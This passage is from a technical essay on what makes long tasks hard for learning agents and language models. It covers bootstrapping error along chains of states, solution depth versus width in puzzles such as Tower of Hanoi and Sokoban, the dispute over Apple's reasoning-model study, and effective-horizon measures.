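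But the agents that people train rarely work like the one in the proof. Wang, Du and colleagues say that almost all earlier analyses depended on T because the methods they studied used dynamic programming, which calculates the value of each state from the estimated value of the next. They avoided this by evaluating whole episodes, but DQN and most of its successors still calculate values from later estimates.

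### Small errors along a chain of 4,096 states

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested what happens as that chain gets longer. Their combination lock is a line of states with two actions in each. The right action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the beginning. The agent receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches the end. The right action in each state is chosen at random and then fixed, so the agent has to memorise the sequence.

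Park and colleagues supplied data that covered the whole lock evenly, so the agent never had to find the solution by exploring. They trained two versions of DQN without discounting on locks of 256 to 4,096 states, one with a backup length of 1 and the other with a backup length of 64. Each version got the kind of data that suited it best. With the longer backup, information from the end of the longest lock had to pass through about 64 updates instead of 4,096. The success rate of the 1-step version fell faster as the locks grew.

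Two measurements point to the reason. The *TD error*, the gap between an estimate and the target computed from the next estimate, was similar for both versions. The *Q error*, the gap between an estimate and the true value, was much larger for the 1-step version and increased with distance from the end. In this task, the true value is minus the number of steps left. If every estimate is too high by 0.01 compared with its target, the TD error is only 0.01 everywhere, but the errors add up to about 41 over 4,096 links, compared with 0.64 over 64 links.

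A wrong action in the lock's first state adds one step, so the values of the two actions differ by just 1, while both are around −4,100 on the longest lock. A mistake further along loses more progress, so the difference is bigger. The Q errors are therefore largest where the two actions are closest in value, although an error that affects both equally doesn't change which one the agent chooses.

Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower updates of the network that supplies the targets helped the 1-step version little or not at all. Park and colleagues concede that some other combination of settings might work, but they claim that learning with 1-step updates scales badly, meaning that it may take an unreasonable amount of computing and tuning.

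As in the maze, an agent that has learned the right values can open the lock without search, however long it is.

### A billion steps of robot data

Park and colleagues then tested agents on four simulated robot tasks. In the first, an arm has to move eight cubes to given positions. In the next two, the arm presses buttons to solve versions of the puzzle Lights Out, one with 20 buttons and one with 24. In the last, a humanoid has to walk through a giant maze. The agents learned from datasets of one million to one billion steps, recorded from scripted behaviour unrelated to the test goals. To reduce other sources of difficulty, Park and colleagues gave the agents exact positions instead of camera images and removed goals that might have required them to generalise beyond the data.

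Even with a billion steps, four standard methods all scored 0% on the cubes, and none exceeded 19% on either puzzle. The same methods generally did well with two cubes or 16 buttons.

Park and colleagues tried nine remedies that left the horizon unchanged, including networks of up to 591 million parameters, transformers, more expressive policies, larger batches and five times as much training. Some helped in the humanoid maze, but none worked across all four tasks.

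Two other kinds of shortening worked better. One was a longer backup length, 25 steps for the puzzles and 50 for the other tasks. The other was a hierarchical policy, in which an upper level picks a subgoal 25 or 50 steps away and a lower level picks the actions to reach it. Even with perfect values, an agent has to learn which action suits each distant goal, and a subgoal makes that easier. The paper's own method, SHARSA, combines the two. Double SHARSA also uses learned values to choose the low-level actions. The table gives average success rates in per cent, after a billion recorded steps for the first three tasks and 100 million for the maze.

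| Task | Imitation | Imitation with subgoals | Bootstrapping, n = 1 | Bootstrapping, n = 25 or 50 | SHARSA | Double SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 0 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 16 |
| 20-button puzzle | 0 | 5 | 16 | 71 | 96 | 98 |
| 24-button puzzle | 0 | 4 | 16 | 36 | 71 | 72 |
| Humanoid maze | 6 | 27 | 36 | 91 | 53 | 68 |

The two bootstrapping columns are the cleanest comparison, because their networks and training objectives differed only in backup length. Backup length made a large difference on three tasks but none on the cubes, where only the methods with subgoals made any progress. In the maze, a method that does not bootstrap reached 76%, which fits the idea that errors along the bootstrapping chain hurt performance.

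However, the experiment does not isolate length, because the harder puzzle also has more possible states. Its 20 buttons have about a million on-off patterns, compared with about 65,000 for 16 buttons. The remedies are also imperfect. Multi-step backups assume that short stretches of the recorded behaviour are close to optimal, and SHARSA's score on the cubes fell from 36% to 21% when the data grew from 100 million steps to a billion.

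No method in the table uses a model to predict what its actions will do, and Park and colleagues left model-based methods for future work. The bootstrapping agents improved because information passed through fewer updates in training, and they still acted without search. SHARSA is a less clear case because, whenever it acts, it draws 32 possible subgoals from its imitation policy, scores them with a learned value function and pursues the best. This is a shallow comparison of possible futures. Without it, SHARSA would be much the same as imitation with subgoals, which solved only 5% of the 20-button puzzles. Park and colleagues also tried training the upper level to produce a good subgoal directly, but it did worse, especially on the puzzles. They attribute this to the training method, which follows gradients that make little sense when a button can only be on or off. The result may therefore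 reflect a difficulty in training such a policy, and it does not establish that the task requires comparing subgoals when acting.

A perfect planner would not necessarily have solved the problem either. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* gave trained policies an ideal planner that supplied optimal subgoals a fixed, short distance away. Imitation policies trained on distant goals still did much worse than those trained on near ones, though the gap was smaller for policies trained by reinforcement learning. The paper's explanation for the gap is that a distant goal carries little information about the next action. If a robot has to move three objects, for example, up to six orders lead to the same final arrangement, so the policy learns to rely less on the goal.

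### More actions under the same rules

A better test of length would add actions to a task and leave everything else unchanged. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, comes close. It used tasks for language-model agents that kept the decision rules and reasoning the same and varied only the number of actions needed for success. Longer versions made training severely unstable. The study attributes this to the agent rarely succeeding and to the difficulty of telling which of its many actions led to a success when it does.

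The study also found that shortening tasks helped on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. It shortened them either by letting agents use higher-level actions that bundle several steps, a more flexible relative of action repeat, or by splitting the goal into subgoals. Agents trained this way also did better on versions of the task longer than those they had trained on.

*h1* (2025) analyzes the first problem with a simplified mathematical model in which the agent earns a reward only if every step is right. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 12% of 20-step tasks but about one in 38,000 tasks of 100 steps. It then learns nothing from nearly all of its attempts, and the number of attempts needed for each useful update grows exponentially with task length. Starting with short tasks and gradually lengthening them avoids this exponential growth,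 as does rewarding each correct step. This is consistent with Wang, Du and colleagues, because their agent deliberately explores a small set of states and reuses everything it sees, while the agent in *h1* only samples its own attempts and learns from the final result.

Training on short tasks does not always carry over to long ones. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) trained a small language model on four-step workflows until it completed all of them. The model then completed 25% of eight-step workflows and none with 16 steps. Past the fourth step, its accuracy per action was 69% in the eight-step tasks, even when all the earlier steps were correct. Four such steps in a row would succeed 22% of the time, so compounding errors explain most of the failures. They don't explain why accuracy per action fell to 69%, and then to 50% in the 16-step tasks.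 Longer workflows also give the model more to keep track of, and the experiment did not separate this effect from the effect of length.

Training directly on the longer workflows gave better results, but workflow length is again confounded with the number of workflows. The same 800 example actions make 200 workflows of four steps or only 50 of sixteen.

### Horizon as delay of feedback

In all these cases, length does harm partly because the agent has to wait to find out how it did. Ajeya Cotra defined a horizon by that delay in a 2020 draft report that forecast when AI might transform the world. Her "effective horizon length" adds a third meaning of "effective horizon", alongside 1/(1−γ) and Laidlaw's measure. Epoch AI summarises it as roughly the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to a model has improved or worsened its performance. For a model that answers true-or-false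 questions about a sentence, it might be the length of the sentence.

The delay before useful feedback can differ greatly from the episode length T. A robot that earns a reward for every metre it walks may get useful feedback within seconds, even if its episodes last all day. Someone running a company may wait years to learn whether a strategy worked.

Cotra measured the delay in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. She considered delays from 1 to a billion subjective seconds, or about 32 years. The choice strongly affects her forecast, because each data point takes proportionally more computing to collect as the delay grows. Her central estimate of the computing needed to train a transformative model with a network comparable to the brain was about 10³² operations for short horizons and 10³⁷ for long ones.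 She named the length of the delay as the largest source of uncertainty.

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, found that performance, suitably measured, followed a power law in model size and the number of interactions across a range of environments. They also tested how the amount of training needed depends on horizon length, using a toy task based on images of handwritten digits. A longer horizon mostly changed the power law's coefficient rather than its exponent, so it increased the amount of training needed without much changing how that amount grows with model size.

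The number of samples was the sum of a fixed part, which depended on the task, and a part proportional to the horizon. If the fixed part is large, doubling a short horizon barely increases the number of samples, and doubling the horizon comes close to doubling the samples only when the horizon is already long.

The result does not carry over directly to Cotra's definition. Hilton and colleagues used "horizon length" to mean, in effect, the discount horizon in training, which is a setting of the agent. Their toy task also left out the difficulty of finding rare rewards, which makes many slow tasks hard.

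The delay is also not a fixed property of a task. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, an essay by a researcher at Epoch AI, argues that the delay is too hard to measure to be of much use in predicting how much compute training will take. People who learn to run a company don't wait years for every lesson, and a model can learn most of what it needs from tasks with quick feedback before it attempts the slow one. Language models already learn from quick feedback. In the essay's terms, their initial training has a horizon of 1, because they get feedback immediately on every word they predict.

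### Long episodes with little to look ahead to

These results support using T as a sign that training may be difficult. When an agent learns by bootstrapping, or from a single reward at the end, a larger T usually means that learning needs more data, is less stable, or both. The strength of this effect depends on the backup length, the spacing of rewards and the size of the state space.

A long episode does not necessarily require an agent to search far ahead when it acts. In another of Pardo and colleagues' examples, an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0 or jump for a reward of 1, after which it loses 1 on every remaining step. The best plan is to wait until the last step and then jump. With no discounting, an agent that knows how many steps remain needs to look only two steps ahead, whether the episode lasts ten steps or ten million. If at least two steps remain, waiting and then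 jumping earns 1 over the next two steps, while jumping now earns 1 and then loses it. If one step remains, the agent should jump.

Longer episodes could still make search more useful indirectly. If a long chain of updates has made an agent's value estimates inaccurate, an accurate model might let it replace part of a bad estimate with predicted rewards. But the lock and robot tasks show that better training can correct much of the same error, so failure on long episodes doesn't by itself show that an agent needed to search.

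## Solution depth and why long solutions can be easy

Episode length depends on time limits and on how well the agent plays. Solution depth, d, depends on neither, because it counts only the actions in the shortest solution. Long tasks seem to require planning, because the chance of guessing a solution falls quickly as d grows. If an agent can choose among b actions at each step, where b is called the *branching factor*, there are bᵈ possible sequences of d actions. In the maze of nine squares, b is 4 and d is 6, so there are 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences of six moves, and only one of them reaches the goal. Adding four squares to the corridor would raise the count to about a million.

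Even as an estimate of how much a planner must examine, bᵈ can be far too high, because many sequences lead to the same state. The maze has only nine squares, so a planner that remembers which squares it has reached never needs to consider more than nine. For the Rubik's Cube, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) discards redundant turns and puts the branching factor at about 13. That gives about 10²⁰ sequences of 18 turns, more than the cube's 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions.

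The bigger problem is that d combines the number of actions the agent has to carry out with the difficulty of choosing each one. A task can require a thousand actions even if each choice is obvious.

### Easy choices and hard ones

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, with a stack of disks of different sizes on the first. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the player must move the top n−1 to the spare peg, move the largest to the third peg, and then move the other n−1 on top of it. The shortest solution for n disks therefore takes twice as many moves as the shortest solution for n−1 disks, plus one. This comes to 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks.

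Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, note that every arrangement of the disks allows either two or three legal moves. That makes roughly 10⁴⁸⁸ sequences of 1,023 moves, though ten disks have only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 arrangements. A player who knows the following rule need not search even those. On the first turn and every other turn after it, move the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, returning from the last peg to the first. On the turns in between, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. (With ten disks, the smallest one goes to the middle peg first.)

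A corridor with the goal 100 steps away is simpler still. An agent that can go forwards or backwards has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 actions, about 10³⁰. But going backwards never helps, so there is only one sensible action at each step, which leaves 1¹⁰⁰ = 1 sequence to consider.

In Lights Out, one of the puzzles Park and colleagues gave their robot arm, pressing a button switches its own light and the lights directly above, below and beside it. The aim is to turn all the lights off. Pressing a button twice has no effect, and the order of presses does not matter, so a solution is just a set of buttons. A 4-by-6 board has 2²⁴ such sets, about 16.8 million. Counting sequences exaggerates the problem even more, because a solution of 12 presses works in any of about 479 million orders.

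Linear algebra solves the puzzle without trying any of them. Each button has the value 1 if it should be pressed and 0 if not. Each light then gives one equation, in which the values of the buttons that affect it must add up to an odd number if the light is on and an even number if it is off. Elimination, the method taught in school for simultaneous equations, solves the 24 equations in about 14,000 elementary steps. On a board of this size, every starting pattern has exactly one solution, so one can work out in advance a fixed list of lights to check for each button. The button should be pressed if an odd number of those lights are on.

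Sokoban is different. The player walks around a walled grid and has to push every box onto a marked square, one box at a time, without ever pulling. A box in an unmarked corner stays there for good. A box against an outer wall can only slide along it, so if there is no marked square along that wall, the level is lost, even if the player has plenty of legal moves left. A mistake in Hanoi costs extra moves, because the player can reverse any move, but the first push in Sokoban can make a level unsolvable. Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026), in *SokoBench*, add that Hanoi has a simple pattern that carries over to larger puzzles, whereas each Sokoban map is unique. A Sokoban level of a dozen moves can therefore demand more looking ahead than ten-disk Hanoi. (Trained networks do solve many Sokoban levels, but whether they search internally is a separate question.)

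### When every move must be right

Errors also compound over a long solution, as in the simplified model from *h1*. If each move succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all d moves succeed with probability pᵈ:

| Reliability per move | 11 moves | 100 moves | 1,023 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 36% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A player who knows the rule for solving the Tower of Hanoi perfectly but makes a mistake on average once in a thousand moves will fail at ten disks almost two times in three. If an examiner marks only complete solutions, these failures look like an inability to plan.

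The formula assumes that errors come at a constant rate and that the player cannot repair them. A player who watches the pegs can recover from a mistake in the Tower of Hanoi, so the formula applies best when someone has to write out the whole solution in advance. If the error rate is constant, the first mistake should come after about the same number of moves on average whether the puzzle has eight disks or twelve, and this can be tested.

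### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known experiment to use solution depth as a measure of difficulty came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They called the minimum number of moves "compositional depth", a term that Wang, Bai and colleagues use differently. They used four puzzles:

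- Tower of Hanoi.
- Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers on a line must change places. With n of each colour it takes (n+1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World, in which the player restacks blocks into a given order.

Shojaee and colleagues tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on progressively larger versions of each puzzle, and collected 25 answers from each model at each size. A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal move made the whole answer count as a failure.

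In every puzzle, accuracy fell as the puzzle grew, eventually to almost zero. On Hanoi, the reasoning models of 2025 began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk attempts and collapsed at nine. Near the point of collapse, the models began to write less reasoning, although most had plenty of their token budget left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked general problem-solving ability and might face a fundamental limit.

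However, solution depth did not predict difficulty across different types of puzzle. Models solved over half of the Hanoi puzzles that took about 100 moves but consistently failed River Crossing puzzles that took 11, with Claude going wrong as early as the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge this and say they use depth mainly to track a model's performance within one type of puzzle. They suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles may be rare in the models' training data. River Crossing moves may also be harder to choose, since each crossing has to leave both banks safe.

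*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) objects that using the minimum number of moves to measure difficulty confuses mechanical execution with the difficulty of solving a problem. Claude Opus wrote most of the text, according to the acknowledgements. The paper gives Hanoi a branching factor of 1 because the solution rule determines each move, even though two or three moves are legal. In Blocks World, the number of possible moves grows with the square of the number of blocks. Finding some solution is easy, since one can take every stack apart and rebuild, but finding the shortest is computationally hard, so the difficulty of choosing moves depends on whether any solution is acceptable.

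Lawsen also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so the experiment had counted models as failing when the puzzle was impossible. Finally, he asked several models to write a short program that solves Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of listing its 32,767 moves. They did this with very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens.

The comment has its own weaknesses. Lawsen admits that he ran too few trials for a strong statistical test. Writing a program also shows that a model can state a famous rule, but not that it can follow the rule for thousands of moves. Token limits do not explain the collapse either. By his estimate of ten tokens a move, the solution for 12 disks fits within 64,000 tokens, but most models failed before nine disks. He suggests that they chose to stop early, and quotes one output to that effect.

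In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They replied that the models made their first wrong move long before they ran out of space, around move 40 or 50 of the 255 that eight disks require. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error rate per move also varied with the size of the puzzle. A model that makes a mistake about once every 45 moves should complete the 31 moves of a five-disk puzzle only half the time, but Claude solved it almost every time. It also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve.

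In their most informative test, Shojaee and colleagues put a solution algorithm in the prompt. For Hanoi they supplied the standard recursive procedure, and the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The models only had to follow the procedure and keep track of the disks, so their failure on long Hanoi puzzles is poor evidence that they needed to search. The same test on Checker Jumping is harder to interpret. The algorithm in that prompt tries each legal move in turn and backs out of dead ends, so following it is a search and takes much longer than listing the solution.

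### One move at a time, and newer models

In 2025, Su and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 attempt the Tower of Hanoi one move at a time, using a software tool that blocked illegal moves and returned the new arrangement after each move. This should have helped if the models' trouble was keeping track of the disks, but they collapsed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote out the whole solution at once. They often went round in loops. With eight disks, about 40% of the time, they returned to an earlier arrangement and repeated what they had done there before. The test covered only two models, with a single run each, but it suggests that losing track of the disks was not the whole problem.

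Even here, the models did not fail for lack of search, because a player can find the best next move from any arrangement by checking each disk once, from largest to smallest. The largest disk's target is the third peg. If a disk is on its target, the next smaller disk has the same target. If not, the next smaller disk's target is the peg that is neither the current disk's position nor its target. The disk to move is the smallest one that is off its target. With ten disks, this takes ten checks.

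With a suitable memory, a small network can follow the recursive procedure for far longer. In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, from scratch and ran it in a loop with a stack of instructions. The network reads only the top instruction. It replaces an instruction to move several disks with three simpler ones: move all but the largest to the spare peg, move the largest, and move the others on top of it. This system solved puzzles with up to 20 disks, which take more than a million moves, without comparing alternative futures. The result shows that a network can carry out a very long solution without search. It doesn't show that the network would discover the rule by itself, because Futuhi and Sturtevant had trained it on the steps of the procedure.

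Newer general-purpose models also do better, though unevenly. In an April 2026 paper, Utsho and colleagues tested six models on nine puzzles. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded at the fourth difficulty level of Hanoi. GPT-5 Pro failed there, but it lasted longest on Checker Jumping and was one of the two strongest models on River Crossing. A single ability to handle long solutions would not explain why the models' ranking changes from puzzle to puzzle.

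The 2026 version of *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu et al., 2025) compares models with and without an external planner on standard planning problems. With the planner, the model only has to translate the problem into a formal description, and conventional search then finds the plan. GPT-5.4 solved 49% of the delivery problems alone and 100% with the planner. On a version of Blocks World with disguised names, its score rose from 33% to 100%. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 97% on both sets with or without the planner. Solution depth was the same for both models, so it cannot explain why only one of them benefited. Gemini may have compared alternatives in its own reasoning before it answered, so the result does not show that it solved the problems without search.

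### Varying one factor at a time

Taking away the choices is a cleaner way to find out what makes long solutions hard. Monti and colleagues did this in January 2026 by reducing Sokoban to a corridor, with the player at one end, a marked square at the other and a single box in between. The solution is to move in one direction the right number of times. They used corridors 5 to 100 squares long, each in four orientations. DeepSeek R1, GPT-5 and GPT-oss 120B had to write out the full list of moves.

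Performance declined consistently once the solution needed more than 25 moves, and each model failed completely once solutions were long enough. Monti and colleagues attribute this both to miscounting the squares and to a limit on forward planning. Miscounting fits better, because a corridor leaves nothing to plan. They also let models hand the problem to a conventional planner, which improved performance only modestly. A planner should have no trouble with a corridor, so most of the remaining errors probably arose when the models described the corridor to the planner or reported its answer.

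Monti and colleagues suggest that a small chance of miscounting at each square, compounded over the corridor, could produce their results. But if that chance were constant, accuracy would fall fastest among the shortest corridors, and instead it stayed high there and dropped quickly only as corridors got longer. The chance of an error per move seems to rise with the length of the task, as in the Hanoi results.

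Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, separate solution length from the number of possible actions and from how much of the state one must check to tell whether a move is legal. They trained small language models on the four puzzles from the Apple paper, at sizes one to seven. The best model solved 97% of new Blocks World puzzles of these sizes and 81% of larger ones, but every model scored 0% on River Crossing.

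The length of the solutions cannot explain that gap. By the paper's counts, River Crossing puzzles at these sizes take 3.5 moves on average, while Blocks World puzzles take 5.9. Mannem and colleagues point instead to the rules. In Blocks World, a solver can tell whether a block can move by looking only at the top of a stack, but a river crossing is legal only if it leaves everybody safe.

Their explanation for Hanoi is less convincing. They attribute the failures to small errors adding up over solutions whose length grows exponentially with the number of disks, but the models already failed at two disks, which take three moves. A shortage of examples may have mattered more, since there were only 42 Hanoi puzzles at the training sizes, compared with 549 for Blocks World.

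A model can also fail because it has trouble interpreting the task's description. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced the names of actions and facts in 40 Blocks World problems with meaningless tokens, leaving the rules and the shortest solutions unchanged. Qwen 2.5-72B produced a valid plan for 67.5% of the problems with the original names and 40.0% with every name replaced. With so few problems, the margins of error are wide and overlap slightly. But neither solution depth nor how hard the choices are for a search program can account for the drop.

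This experiment covers only short solutions. Debnath and colleagues measured each problem's depth by exhaustive search, limited to 12 steps and 5,000 states, and excluded the problems it did not solve. In Blocks World, 126 of 200 problems remained, with depths from 0 to 10 and a median of 4. Measuring solution depth generally requires solving the problem optimally, so researchers often cannot measure it for the tasks where they most want to know it.

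Debnath and colleagues found a good substitute for true depth in an old technique from planning research, which estimates the distance to the goal as if actions never undid anything. Across three kinds of problem, its depth rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the true rankings. But they define a problem's structural difficulty as its depth, so even an accurate estimate does not show how hard each action is to choose.

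### Width instead of depth

Classical planning, the field that solves problems from explicit descriptions of states and actions, has a measure of difficulty called *width*, which is different from the number of steps. Nir Lipovetzky and Hector Geffner defined it in 2012, along with a search procedure, IW(k), whose running time depends on it. They treat a state as a list of facts, such as "block A is on block B". IW(k) explores outwards from the start and keeps a state only if it contains a combination of at most k facts that has not appeared before. With N possible facts, the number of such combinations grows roughly as Nᵏ, which limits how many states the search can keep. If a problem has width k, IW(k) finds a shortest solution.

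The nine-square maze has width 1 because every new square adds a new fact about where the agent is. It would still have width 1 if the corridor were a million squares long. Solution depth would then be over a million, and bᵈ would have more than 600,000 digits, but the search would keep only one state per square.

Width does not explain why Hanoi is easy, however. Suppose each fact gives the peg that one disk is on. Ten disks then give 30 single facts and 405 compatible pairs, or 435 combinations in all. The shortest solution passes through 1,024 arrangements, and IW(k) keeps each one only if it contains a new combination of at most k facts. The width must therefore be at least 3. By the same count, it is at least 5 for 20 disks, and it keeps growing as disks are added. IW(k) does not use the recursive rule, so it must find every arrangement in the solution by search.

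*What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) applies a related idea to networks that choose each action directly from the current state and the goal. The analysis works backwards from the goal to an action that produces it, and then to that action's preconditions, which are achieved one after another. Its version of width is the number of conditions that must be kept true while working on the next. For example, to clear block B when block A is on top of it, one first clears A, then makes sure that the hand is empty without covering A again, and then lifts A. The only condition to keep true is that A is clear, however many blocks there are.

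Mao and colleagues divide planning problems into three classes by how large a network has to be:

- In the easiest class, a network with a fixed number of layers can choose the right action for any number of objects. This requires a simple way to tell which backward step applies.
- In the middle class, the number of conditions to protect stays fixed, but the number of layers may have to grow with the problem. To clear the bottom of a tower, for instance, one may have to follow the blocks upwards one by one to find the top.
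- In the hardest class, the number of conditions to protect grows too. Sokoban is their example of a problem that a network of fixed size probably cannot solve in general.

The network runs again at every step, so even a shallow one can carry out a very long solution if each choice is simple enough. When a choice takes more computation than the layers can provide, the agent needs another source of computation, such as decision-time search.

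For the two easier classes, Mao and colleagues prove that a suitable network exists by showing how to build it. They also trained such networks by reinforcement learning, and the theory correctly predicted the size they needed. The conclusion about Sokoban is less certain, since it rests on the game's known computational hardness. It also concerns whether one network can handle levels of every size, so a fixed network may still play well on small boards.

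## How far ahead a decision must look

An agent with a perfect Q-function never has to look ahead, however long its task is, because the value of each action already accounts for the rewards that can follow it. If it has perfect values only for states, it needs a model and one step of lookahead, and if it has no values, it may have to look as far as the last reward. The lookahead depth a task requires therefore depends on how the agent values the states at the edge of its search.

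### How good the values have to be

Real agents have estimates. Suppose that every estimated state value is within ε of the true one, and that the agent has an exact model of a deterministic task and compares all sequences of h actions. Discounting shrinks the error at the end of each sequence to at most γʰε. If the best action beats the next best by a margin g, the agent is certain to choose correctly when

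2γʰε < g

The factor of 2 covers the case where the estimate is too high for the wrong action and too low for the right one. With γ = 0.99 and a margin of 1, guaranteeing the right choice requires 69 steps of lookahead if the error is 1, but one step if the error is 0.4. Neither episode length nor solution depth appears in the condition, though both can affect it indirectly. In the combination lock that Park and colleagues built, for example, longer chains of updates led to larger errors.

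An agent that chooses badly at every step can lose much more than ε in total. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a bound that Singh and Yee published in 1994. An agent that looks one step ahead loses at most 2γε/(1−γ), which is 198ε at γ = 0.99. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) extends the bound to a search depth of h. With an exact model and a search that always finds the best sequence, it becomes

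loss ≤ 2γʰε / (1−γʰ)

At γ = 0.99, this is about 19ε for 10 steps and 1.2ε for 100. An inexact model or an imperfect search adds further terms, so searching deeper is not always better in practice.

Episode length does appear in the version for tasks with a fixed number of steps. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) considers a planner that calculates values backwards from the end of an episode in blocks of h steps, with an error of up to ε in each update. The planner's loss is at most 2Tε/h, where T is the episode length. In a 1,000-step episode, this limit is 2,000ε for one-step blocks and 200ε for ten-step blocks. A longer episode can therefore increase the loss from a given error, but there is no loss if the error is zero.

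Lookahead may also matter while the agent is still learning its value estimates. *The Role of Lookahead and Approximate Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies an agent that repeatedly estimates the value of its policy with a linear function and then improves the policy. Earlier analyses assumed that these estimates stay bounded, but the paper gives a counterexample and suggests that lookahead may be necessary to keep them bounded.

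All these bounds assume the worst about where the errors fall. An estimate that is 1,000 too high in every state ranks the states perfectly, although its ε is 1,000. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, show how much the ranking matters. They lower the training discount from γ to λγ, where λ is between 0 and 1, and make up for the missing future by adding a guess about the next state's value to each reward:

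new reward = r + (1−λ) × γ × guess(next state)

At λ = 1, the agent faces the original task. At λ = 0, it considers only the next reward and the guess, which is enough to act optimally if the guess is the true optimal value function.

One experiment used two imperfect guesses on a chain of ten states, where the best policy at γ = 0.9 is always to go right, past a penalty. With λ = 0.5, the discount horizon falls from 10 steps to less than 2. The agent failed to learn the best policy when the guess was the values of a short-sighted policy, but succeeded when it was the values of a policy that moves at random. The random policy earned even less from the start than the short-sighted one, but its values followed the same trend along the chain as the optimal values.

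### Looking ahead with the values of random play

The values of random play also rank the moves correctly on every square of the nine-square maze, because a random walker must pass through the squares nearer the goal to reach it. With γ = 0.9 and no time limit, going north at the junction is worth 0.25 if the agent moves at random afterwards, and going south is worth 0.06. The best policy's values are much higher, at 0.81 and 0.66 respectively, but in the same order. An agent that uses the random-play values needs to look only one step ahead at the start, instead of the six steps it needs if it ignores rewards beyond its lookahead.

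*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) turned this observation into a measure of how hard a task is to learn. For deterministic tasks with T steps and A actions, the paper counts the environment steps an algorithm needs to have an even chance of finding an optimal policy.

In the worst case, only one sequence of T actions earns a reward. An agent that tries sequences in random order has an even chance of finding it after trying half of them, which takes about T·Aᵀ/2 steps. No algorithm can do much better on every such task, because each failure rules out only one sequence.

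The effective planning window, W, is the smallest number of steps an agent can look ahead and still always choose correctly, ignoring all later rewards. If an episode has T steps and the agent has A possible actions at each one, an algorithm that tries every sequence of W actions at each step needs at most T²Aᵂ steps in total.

Their own measure starts from the Q-function of random play, Q¹, and repeatedly applies an update called Q-value iteration, or QVI:

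Qⁱ⁺¹(state, action) = r + (highest Qⁱ in the next state)

Each update replaces one step of random play with the best choice. A task is *k-QVI-solvable* if every policy that always picks an action with the highest Qᵏ is optimal. In other words, the agent can consider every sequence of k actions, assume random play afterwards, and still choose correctly. (W has the same definition, except that Q¹ includes only the immediate reward.)

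The agent also has to estimate these values from experience. Laidlaw and colleagues use a simple algorithm called GORP, for Greedy Over Random Policy, which finds the actions for an episode one at a time:

1. List all Aᵏ sequences of k actions that could come next.
2. For each sequence, run m episodes. In each, repeat the actions already chosen, take the k new actions, and then act at random until the end.
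3. Average the rewards from the current step onwards.
4. Keep the first action of the best sequence, and move on to the next step.

GORP does this at each of T steps, and every episode lasts T steps, so it needs T² × Aᵏ × m steps in total. Since m is the same as A raised to the power log_A m, the total is also T² × A^(k + log_A m). Laidlaw's effective horizon is the smallest exponent that works:

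H = min over k of (k + log_A m_k)

Here m_k is the number of trials per sequence that GORP needs at depth k to have an even chance of finding an optimal policy. Suppose a task has four actions, and GORP needs 64 trials per sequence at depth 1 but only 4 at depth 2. The exponents are 1 + 3 = 4 and 2 + 1 = 3, so H is 3 if no other depth does better. H therefore depends on both the depth of the lookahead and the number of trials of random play that each sequence needs.

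GORP resembles a planner, but it makes all its comparisons in real episodes during training. It produces a fixed list of actions that the agent can repeat without searching.

### Tasks of the same length with different H

Four examples from Laidlaw and colleagues show that T, W and H can differ. In the first, only one sequence of actions earns a reward, which comes at the end. The right first action has the highest value under random play, so k is 1. But random play completes the sequence only once in Aᵀ⁻¹ attempts, so GORP needs a very large number of trials and H is close to T.

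The second task gives a reward of 1 for every right action and nothing after a mistake. The next reward is enough to identify the right action, so W is 1. H is also small, because a single trial of the right action earns at least 1, while a trial of a wrong one earns 0.

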